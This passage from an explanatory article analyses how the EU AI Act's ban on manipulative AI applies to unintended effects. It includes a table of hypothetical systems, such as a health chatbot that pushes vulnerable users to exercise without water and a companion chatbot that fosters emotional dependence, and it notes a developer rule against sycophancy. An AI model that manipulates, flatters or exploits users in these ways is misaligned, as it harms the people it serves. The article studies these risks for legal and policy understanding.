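If "incidental" instead covers every by-product, the company must still have taken precautions. An indifferent objective could be one of them, but it would be a poor one against a side effect that the company could have foreseen. The Commission suggests measures such as telling users how the system works and what it can't do, giving them suitable controls, and following industry standards for safe development.

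Here is how the ban might apply to four systems. The chatbot for healthy living is the Commission's example, and the other assessments are tentative.

| System | Unintended effect | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for healthy living | Exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water | Prohibited if serious injury is reasonably likely and the company has not taken appropriate precautions |
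| Companion chatbot | Makes users emotionally dependent and less willing to stop | Possibly prohibited, if the dependence is likely to cause serious psychological harm |
| Game matchmaker | Leads newcomers to overrate a mace and spend $5 instead of $2 | Probably allowed, because a loss of $3 is not significant harm |
| News recommender | Makes a reader more fearful about crime | Probably allowed, unless the fear leads to a seriously harmful decision |

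The matchmaker might still violate EU consumer law, which the Commission uses as a guide to the third condition. Under that law, it can be enough that an unfair practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy.

### The ban in late 2026

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, but there has been little experience of enforcing it. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the enforcement rules and said that countries were still designating the responsible authorities. Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, partly because they had few concrete cases to judge it by.

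The EU amended the Act in the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026 (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*). A new ban on non-consensual AI-generated sexual content and on child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The guidelines of February 2025 do not cover the new prohibitions, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. They remain a useful guide to how the Commission interprets the law on manipulation, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what "purposefully" means or how far the exception for incidental behaviour extends.

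### Rules that developers set for themselves

A developer's own rules can apply to behaviour far too mild for the law. Anthropic's rule against sycophancy, for example, requires no proof that Claude meant to flatter or that the user was harmed. Like other form-based rules, it can still miss side effects that don't show in the reply.
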